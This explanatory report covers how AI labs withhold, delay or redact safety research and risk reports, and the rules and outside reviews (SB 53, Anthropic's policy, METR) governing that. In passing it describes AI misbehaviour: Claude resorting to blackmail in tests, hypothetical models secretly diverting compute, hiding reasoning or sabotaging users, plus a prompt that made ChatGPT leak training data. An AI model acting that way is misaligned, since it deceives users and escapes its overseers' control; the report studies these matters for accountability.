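The outlets that summarised the article all drew on the same reporting, so their agreement does not confirm it. DeepMind's reply confirms part of it, since ITdaily reports that the company acknowledged a change of policy but said it still shared a great deal of research. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* (2025), a blog summary of the article, gives the fullest version of the company's defence. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the new process saved researchers wasted work by telling them early what they could publish. It also said it followed responsible disclosure for security flaws, giving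 the affected company time to fix them.

This last policy would justify delaying a paper on ChatGPT until OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but not blocking it permanently. Outsiders cannot tell whether the paper was delayed or blocked, because it is not public.

Unlike the exceptions of 2023 and 2024, the embargo has an end date, but papers that DeepMind blocks outright have no release date. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some scientists left because of it. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under such rules DeepMind would be unlikely to release another system like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as readily.

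The embargo did not break the White House or Seoul commitments, because Google had not promised in either to publish its research papers. It is unclear how much of the affected work was safety research. A comparison of Gemini with GPT-4, for example, might concern how well each writes software or how easily each gives dangerous advice.

### What staff say about unpublished safety work

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, examines whether laboratories withhold safety research specifically. Its author searched for the laboratories' publication policies, collected public comments by staff, and questioned current and former employees. The author warns that the result is neither thorough nor balanced, and is confident that leading laboratories withhold some safety research but much less confident about why.

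Accounts from OpenAI differ on how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. He added that most of this work went unpublished and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it published most of its research relevant to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work in general and Gao was describing a small part of it.

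Gao also said that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure, and that colleagues attempting the same work might report otherwise. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. An unnamed former policy researcher told the essay's author that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work on controlling far more capable AI and later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

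French-Owen, Gao and Adler described under their own names what they had seen themselves, which makes their accounts the best testimony in this report. None of them identified a specific unpublished paper, so readers can't judge whether OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the work.

For Google DeepMind, the author relied on the Financial Times article, so the essay is not independent support for it.

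Two unnamed Anthropic researchers gave similar accounts about two years apart. In late 2023, one said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The author's impression was that the company weighed each case, including commercial costs, but leaned towards publishing. In 2025, the other said researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Current employees have reasons to describe their company kindly, but both accounts fit an Anthropic researcher's earlier public statement that the company considers each release separately.

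### Ordinary reasons, and less ordinary ones

The essay's author thinks that ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a laboratory in a hurry to release its next model may prefer that its researchers spend that time applying the result. Some safety work consists of small engineering improvements to methods others have published, and a team may not think any one of them worth a paper. An outsider would still benefit from knowing about these improvements, since together they might matter a good deal.

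Laboratories do not need an exception to withhold work for these reasons. A clause about hazards does not apply to a result that a laboratory never wrote up, because the laboratory has not judged it hazardous. Publishing short research notes, as the author recommends, would release more of this work than a stricter rule on hazards would.

The author also lists two reasons for secrecy beyond the usual grounds. A language model trained on papers about AI deception might become more likely to deceive, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner doubts that researchers' silence would make much difference among the trillions of words in the training data, and he suggests filtering the data instead. Publishing early findings might also cause a false alarm, which would make people less likely to believe later warnings. That could justify a delay of a few weeks while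 a team repeats an experiment, but a company could call almost any unwelcome result preliminary.

More worryingly, the author suggests that companies might hoard safety research to gain an advantage over rivals. A company that sells itself as the safest has a reason to keep its methods secret, particularly if it expects stricter laws that its rivals would struggle to meet. It might also hide a safety method that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

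The evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge comes mainly from another industry. In an April 2025 study summarised in the essay, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work on self-driving cars about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge. A passenger in a self-driving car benefits directly from its safety, but one reader of the essay pointed out that a customer who picks a safer AI company gets only a tiny share of any reduction in existential risk, so companies have little to gain by advertising it. The author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate, since a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks would alarm both a business customer and a researcher worried about catastrophe.

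Publishing can also hurt the company that does it. Another reader recalled that after Anthropic reported tests in which its Claude model resorted to blackmail, many news articles vilified Claude, although in that reader's view Anthropic was the only company openly publishing such research. Someone else replied that the press had mistaken some of the behaviour for an intended feature. Either way, an executive at a rival company could have concluded that it was safer to say nothing.

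### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of the article. Four anonymous people told Wired that this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. According to people familiar with the matter, he wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He declined to comment to Wired and now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

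OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Wired also obtained a memo that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that he did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

The memo is the strongest evidence in the case, because a named executive wrote it and Wired had a copy. It does not show that OpenAI blocked any paper, but it resembles the account of the former policy researcher who found it harder to publish a problem without a solution. Such a preference would not look like censorship to people inside the company, since nobody has to forbid a paper on job losses if researchers must first find a solution to them. A hazard exception would not cover such a paper, because a forecast of job losses gives an attacker nothing to use.

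OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. This supports its claim to take the subject seriously, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI treats unwelcome findings by permanent staff.

When Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he was not the first person there to have trouble over publishing research. Sam Altman had previously rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

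### What the compliance scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a company a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%.

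None of the 30 items measures how much of its safety research a company shares. The closest is "Advance AI safety research", which a company earns by producing research or by developing tools for safeguards and safety tests. A company that finished 100 studies and published one would earn the same point as one that published all of them. Twelve of the sixteen companies earned the point, including OpenAI for its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, and Anthropic for describing its research directions.

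Four more items cover "information sharing" and count only private channels. Wang and colleagues required the shared information to go beyond what was already public, so they rejected Meta's argument that publishing material about its models met the commitment. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven earned another because their forum, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum, shared sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models, and both therefore got full marks for information sharing. The marks do not measure what the companies sent through these channels.

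The scores also cannot show how companies used the exception for dangerous-capability tests. Only five companies earned the point for publishing safety evaluations of severe risks, and a company that ran such tests but responsibly kept the results private would have scored zero, the same as a company that ran none.

Wang and colleagues concede that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any evidence, which is a limit of the public record more than of the method. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did. The wording also caused difficulty. Two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

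### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report and no exception

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, claiming that it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that the model almost certainly fell within the White House commitments, under which Google had promised a report. A spokesperson told them on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still had not published one when the article appeared a week later.

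Google DeepMind published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). A longer report came in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring them.

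In its statements to Fortune, Google did not argue that the missing information was hazardous or commercially sensitive. The White House exception might have excused leaving out a passage on biological weapons, but not the whole report.

Neither set of commitments gives a deadline for a report, so Google could release the model before its report and still claim to have met them. Google had also labelled the model a "preview", which made it debatable when deployment had begun. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to set a timetable for its reports.

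Google was also slow to explain outsiders' role in testing the model, a point on which the Seoul commitments allow no exception. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institutes had tested it. In August, Google said that the British institute had. It is hard to see why disclosing this would have been dangerous in April if it was safe in August.

That spring, OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. The omission may well have been consistent with the July 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than any already released.

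### When companies cite hazard in public

There are few publicly known cases of a laboratory citing hazard as its reason for withholding a named piece of safety research. The clearest is Microsoft's work on disguising ricin from DNA screening, because the company announced that it was restricting data and explained why.

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers delayed a paper for security reasons, having found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce training data, including people's private details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published after the company had patched the flaw, writing that they believed it was now safe to share the finding. OpenAI later treated such requests as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. The delay, the reason for it and when it ended are all public, and the case shows that DeepMind's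 disclosure policy can work as the company described it in 2025.

Companies have been more willing to cite danger when restricting a model than when withholding a paper. OpenAI did so with GPT-2. In 2026 Anthropic limited the full version of Claude Mythos to trusted partners because it was skilled at finding software flaws, according to a news page that also carries Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company can hardly keep quiet about a restricted model that it wants partners to use, whereas outsiders don't notice when a paper goes unpublished.

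The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence about how often laboratories withhold research because they consider it hazardous. A laboratory that follows a policy like Conjecture's, and avoids hinting that it has hazards to hide, would produce no public case.

Material that would qualify as hazardous can also stay private for other reasons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology oversaw an exercise in which participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems, but the institute never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told Wired that it withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some of the methods would plausibly have justified redaction, so outsiders would have believed officials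 if they had cited hazard instead.

### Why counting papers does not settle it

DeepMind publishes hundreds of papers a year, which is a fair answer to the charge that it has stopped publishing. It is also accused of withholding particular papers, and outsiders can't judge that from the number published because they don't know how many results it has finished.

An embargo barely affects the number of papers a laboratory publishes each year. Suppose a laboratory finishes 300 papers a year at a steady rate, then begins to hold 60 of them for six months each. It publishes 270 in the first year, because 30 are still waiting at the end of the year. It publishes 300 in every later year, although those 60 still come out six months late. If the laboratory also blocks 20 unflattering papers a year and hires enough people to write 20 more on other subjects, the count doesn't change.

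The result also depends on what counts as safety research. Suppose a company completes 40 studies of existential risk and publishes 35, and completes 200 studies of practical safety and publishes 30. It has published 88% of the first group but 27% of all 240 studies. Gao and French-Owen could both cite those figures in support of their views.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests comparing publication rates for safety papers and other papers over time. A sudden fall in safety papers alone would be worth investigating. It could mean that managers had become stricter, that researchers had moved to product work, or that they had started posting short notes instead of writing papers. A count also gives a paper with its main finding removed the same weight as a complete one, unless its authors mark what they cut.

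## 2025 and 2026: rules that require notice of each redaction

Outsiders can judge what a company has cut from a document only if the company marks the cuts. Two rules now require this. SB 53, a California law in effect since 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they must publish. In July 2026 Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in its periodic risk reports. Both rules cover documents about risk and how a company manages it, but not research papers, so a laboratory that shelves a paper still doesn't have to tell anyone.

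### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose a policy instead. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was meant to carry out their recommendations. An analysis for the State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1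 billion of damage. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

The report is due before or at the model's release. The White House and Seoul commitments had no such deadline, which is how Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card. Calling a model a "preview" would not by itself avoid the deadline, because the Act counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it. However, a company might try to fit a preview into the Act's exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

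The redaction clause in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.law, allows cuts that are necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. This list is closed and does not include embarrassment, whereas OpenAI's promise about model reports uses "such as" to introduce its exceptions. The Act does not define a trade secret, though, and a company might argue that a bad test result is one because rivals would use it in their advertising. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Act also does not weigh the secret against the public's interest, so a developer may make any cut necessary to protect a trade secret, however useful the passage would have been.

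SB 53 requires a developer that redacts to "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. A black bar alone is not enough, but a note such as "two paragraphs removed on how a tester got round our filter for questions about nerve agents, to protect public safety" would cover both. The duty resembles the Vaughn index that American courts require of government agencies, except that nobody can demand the missing text under SB 53 and have a judge rule on the refusal.

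The duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". If describing a cut would reveal what was cut, the company can describe it more vaguely, and in an extreme case perhaps not at all. This sensibly allows for what Bostrom called attention hazards, but it also means companies may give the least explanation for the redactions outsiders most want to know about.

### Keeping the text, and the fine

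The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. Suppose a company blacks out a test result in March 2026, citing public safety, and an employee tells the state's Attorney General in 2029 that the result was only embarrassing. The company should still have the passage, so both accounts can be checked against it. But the Act doesn't require the company to send the passage to anyone in the meantime, or to publish it once the danger has gone. After five years the company may delete the passage.

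Every three months by default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't obtain them through records requests.

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company that barely counts as large, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue. A report with an unexplained redaction is probably not compliant, but it is unclear whether ten such redactions in one report would count as one violation or ten. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller developer that failed to explain a redaction would break the law without risking this fine. Smaller developers' reports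 need only basic facts such as the release date and supported languages, which leaves little to redact.

The Act also protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, the people best placed to spot a bad redaction. A company may not use a contract to stop them from telling the Attorney General about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. An ordinary confidentiality agreement therefore can't prevent such an employee from reporting that the company redacted a passage as dangerous when it was only embarrassing.

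### Summaries need no black bars

Companies must give notice when they redact something, but large developers need to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. A two-page summary of a forty-page assessment omits most of it without redacting anything, so the company doesn't have to give notice of what it left out.

Suppose a company runs twelve tests of whether its model helps people make weapons, and one gives a worrying result. The company has to describe the redaction if it publishes the full assessment with that test blacked out. If it instead publishes a summary of only its general conclusion, readers may never learn that the test took place.

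The Act's ban on false or misleading statements limits this. A developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, so it couldn't safely write that all its tests were reassuring if one was not. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company could well believe that one odd result didn't change its overall conclusion about risk. An outsider would need to know about the test to dispute that.

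The ban covers more documents than the redaction clause does, because it applies to a developer's statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear, including in a voluntary report. A company could therefore break the law by cutting a passage in a way that made the rest of such a report misleading, even if the redaction clause did not apply.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended Act follows SB 53 closely, including on redaction. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

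The EU instead published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security concerns the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model.

Signatories give the public only summarised versions, and only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks from these models. They may remove sensitive commercial information and material that would weaken their safety or security measures if published. The Code doesn't require them to mark where they removed material.

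A European regulator can therefore compare a company's public summary with the fuller report, which a Californian official can't do without obtaining the text. A European reader may not know that the two differ. The Code's approach works well if the regulator has the staff and the will to make the comparison. California's approach lets journalists and researchers ask about specific redactions but gives them no way to get an answer. Meta declined to sign the Code, so the Code's publication clauses do not bind it.

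### Anthropic's section 3.5

Anthropic's promise is voluntary and more specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for managing catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. These reports must cover the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the company's view of the overall risk. Version 3.4 of the policy, the fourth revision in under five months, took effect on 8 July 2026.

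Section 3.5 lists four reasons for redacting a report:

- legal compliance, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties;
- intellectual property, which includes training methods and "other confidential business information";
- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm;
- the privacy of individuals.

The reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so Anthropic could redact a passage for another reason without breaking the policy, as long as it disclosed the redaction. It promises to aim for as few redactions as possible. The reference to contracts has the same weakness as the White House's wording of September 2023, since a company helps write its own contracts.

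Anthropic says it "will" disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version, but it will only "aim to" give a brief justification, which it warns will often be very high-level. A missing justification would therefore not clearly breach the commitment, though an undisclosed redaction would. SB 53 is stricter because it requires the justification.

The policy's grounds for redaction are also looser than those Anthropic has given in its reports. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic redacted text that would "directly increase risks related to misuse", or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". A later report under version 3 of the policy has nearly the same statement, without the word "directly". Under both statements, Anthropic weighs commercial secrecy against public benefit but applies no such test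 to misuse. Section 3.5 has no balancing test for either, though Anthropic could easily add the one it already uses for commercial secrets.

### Who approves a risk report

Anthropic's experts draft the risk report, and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board.

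The board and the Trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards. The policy does not name anyone who must approve a particular redaction, so whoever approves the report presumably decides. Under section 3.6, outside reviewers may comment on the redactions in some cases.

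Employees provide another check, though version 3.4 narrowed it. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read the unredacted report. Anthropic now promises to share it with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions, which means most staff may see a redacted report. It explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The same update promised to notify the public of each redaction. The 200 readers still far outnumber the two executives who approve the report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

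The promise of notice covers only risk reports. Anthropic also publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, "in redacted form", but has made no similar promise about it. A later Anthropic system card links to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the policy says the company addresses SB 53's requirements in documents of that kind. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. If section 3.5 is outside the framework Anthropic uses to comply with the law, violating that section would probably not lead to a fine.

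### What the redactions look like

Version 3.4 added the promise to disclose redactions, and Anthropic said its previous risk report, from February 2026, already met this standard. That report's table of contents lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on levels of protection and one on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both 7.7 and the appendix after it start on page 100.

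The contents list shows that an appendix exists and where it was, but not its title or length. McCaslin and colleagues' invented example was more informative because it showed how much was missing. Some of the February redactions were smaller. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out.

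A general statement of grounds at the front of a report, like the one in the pilot, also doesn't tell readers whether Anthropic removed a given passage to prevent misuse or to protect its business. Readers of the GPT-4 report had the same problem. Labeling each redaction "misuse" or "commercial" would fix this and would seldom reveal anything sensitive.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, published on 14 August and covering the period up to 15 July, was the first after the change. It has a subsection on the scope and transparency of redactions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic redacted one incident in full. Readers learned something about the incident's importance from a review by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had given the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and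 code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

The model's review took 24 minutes. It first noted a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. But it judged the redacted incident one of the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. It wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic printed this criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident redacted.

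A review by the company's own model is weak evidence that the redaction was wrong, but readers learned from it that the missing item bore heavily on the report's subject, which a black bar alone would not show. Like the reporting rates in Jin and colleagues' game, this kind of information would plausibly help readers interpret a silence, and a company can provide it without describing the item.

### Omissions that nobody marks

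The August report also describes a problem that a rule about redactions can't reveal. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched for misuse and found none that was clearly concerning.

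The February report had not mentioned this, because Anthropic had not yet considered those platforms as a source of risk. In August, it revised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had not redacted anything about the problem in February, so there was no redaction to mark. It disclosed the problem four months after fixing it, which is a good example of ending a security secret on time, but it did so because it chose to look for other weaknesses and report them.

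The blogger thezvi (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic's safety arguments, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports at first. He found a good deal of new and alarming information in the 186 pages that Anthropic had not been obliged to publish. His view was favourable only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A rule that requires notice of each redaction makes that presumption more reasonable for text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, but not for facts that were never in the draft.

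### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's closest equivalent is its promise about model reports in the Preparedness Framework, but that promise doesn't commit the company to marking each redaction. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, focuses on informing governments. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses a serious unaddressed risk, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities, subject to confidentiality and to concerns about proprietary and sensitive information.

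SB 53 adds legal requirements to these promises when a company's model and revenue pass the law's thresholds. OpenAI may still rely on its own looser wording in documents the law doesn't require, but it must describe and justify its redactions in any report it publishes to comply with the law.

| Text | Grounds | Harm required | Decider | Notice | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in effect since January 2026 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, legal duties | Redaction must be necessary | Developer; Attorney General can sue | Character and justification, as far as secrecy allows | None; developer keeps the text for five years |
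| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Developer; state can sue | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 |
| EU Code, 2025 | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | Not stated | Company; AI Office receives the fuller report | None required | None |
| Anthropic, section 3.5, July 2026 | Law and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, others | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report | Existence of each redaction; aims to give a brief reason | None |
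| OpenAI, 2025 | Intellectual property, safety, others | "Where necessary" | OpenAI | None promised | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Proprietary and sensitive information | Not stated | Google DeepMind | None promised | None |

None of the texts requires a company to restore a passage once the reason for cutting it no longer applies. Anthropic could do this with little extra work, because each of its risk reports already has to discuss what has changed since the last one. It could list the earlier redactions there and restore passages that no longer need to be withheld, such as the details of a flaw it has since fixed.

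### What these rules leave out

In 2026 the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act did not apply to that decision because they regulate developers, and the EU Code binds only the companies that sign it. A company could therefore have to explain a redaction in its account of a test even though the government's testing criteria were unpublished.

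These rules leave out research papers, which is the larger omission. SB 53 requires a framework and a report on each model, so a company can comply fully without publishing any research. A company may also remove the main finding from a paper before submitting it to a conference, and no rule requires it to note the removal in the paper.

Anthropic's policy applies to some research indirectly, because a risk report has to document evidence about the abilities and behaviour of the models it covers. If a team finds that a current Claude model hides its reasoning, the next report should include the finding or mark its redaction. But Anthropic could keep a general method for preventing hidden reasoning private without marking anything, even though it might help every other laboratory, because the method isn't evidence about a particular model.

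SB 53 would divide the 20 awkward results withheld by Lab B, the invented laboratory, in the same way. Suppose one of them shows that a safeguard against weapons questions fails in long conversations. If Lab B is a large developer and found this while assessing a new model for catastrophic risk, it must reflect the result in its published summary. If a research team found it six months after the release, in a project outside that assessment, the report is already out and Lab B can leave the paper unpublished. Forecasts of job losses and studies of emotional dependence on chatbots would not have to be disclosed in either case, because neither concerns a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it.

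## 2026: outsiders who can see withheld material

A reader who sees a marked redaction knows that something is missing but not whether the company was right to remove it. An outsider who has read the missing passage can tell readers whether she thinks the redaction was justified, if the company lets her publish her opinion. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders this kind of access. The terms differ in how much the outsiders see and in who makes the final decision about what they publish.

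### When Anthropic must let someone look

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes external review, in which an outside organisation reads the private version of a risk report and publishes comments on it. Anthropic says it will work towards doing this routinely, but it has promised to do so only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

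A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress runs at double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling is a demanding standard. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year with two years' worth of progress would multiply it by about 81.

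Version 3.4 also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That may be a sensible definition of the danger, but it is an odd trigger for outside review, because Anthropic could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without having to show anyone an unredacted report.

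The condition is also unrelated to weapons. If Anthropic redacted most of a chapter on biological risk, it would not have to show the missing pages to a reviewer, however important they were, unless a model in the same report had crossed the research threshold.

The second condition is better drafted than the first, which uses the words "we conclude" without specifying who decides. A report is significantly redacted if a reasonable outside safety researcher would think the missing information important, and if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with Anthropic. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this judgement, so the two executives who approve the report can't block a finding by the Trust. Employees who read the full text can also complain if they think the public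 version is significantly redacted.

The Trust can get around both conditions by requesting an outside review of all or part of any risk report, a power it has had since April 2026. The review may be public or private, and a private one would inform the trustees but not the public.

### Who the reviewers are and what they may say

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities. Their organisation must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and neither the people doing the work nor their superiors can have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also rules out, for example, teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. These requirements are hard to meet because few organisations have the expertise, and those that do acquired much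 of it by working with AI companies.

Anthropic must give reviewers the full report, except for what the law forbids it to share and what it must withhold to protect a legal right, such as the right to treat something as confidential. It may split the report among several reviewers if at least one of them reads each section. A biologist and a specialist in research automation might then each find their own section sound and miss a contradiction between the two, because neither has read both.

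Besides commenting on the evidence and reasoning, the reviewers answer four questions about redactions:

1. What, in general terms, did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Does any redaction bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

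The third question supplies the balancing test that section 3.5 lacks, and someone who does not work for the company applies it. The fourth may help readers more, because if a reviewer disputes the risk estimate and the disputed evidence is redacted, readers at least learn that they are missing evidence that matters.

Reviewers may not reveal confidential information such as a model's size, cost or design. Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish, and they may criticise its conduct during the review. But section 3.6 does not oblige Anthropic to restore a passage when a reviewer objects to its removal. A reviewer's objection is also weaker because it comes late. Anthropic normally sends the report to the board and the Trust after the two executives have approved it, then sends it to reviewers within a week and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to move the review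 earlier.

### What METR has said about the redactions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with varying mandates to discuss redactions. For its review of the pilot report, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented briefly on Anthropic's redaction choices. Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review during the exchange, so some of the benefit came before publication. The reviewers also warned that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the process.

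The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that the model secretly works against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version in March. METR thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. It also assessed the redactions on four criteria.

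METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was narrower. METR read the redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on particular redactions, and METR did not consider whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate.

A shorter statement about withheld material can be almost as useful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose but had no right to approve the report. METR told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance is more credible from METR than it would be from a company describing its own report,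 because METR had much less reason to mislead readers.

### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

The hardest case came in November 2026, when METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

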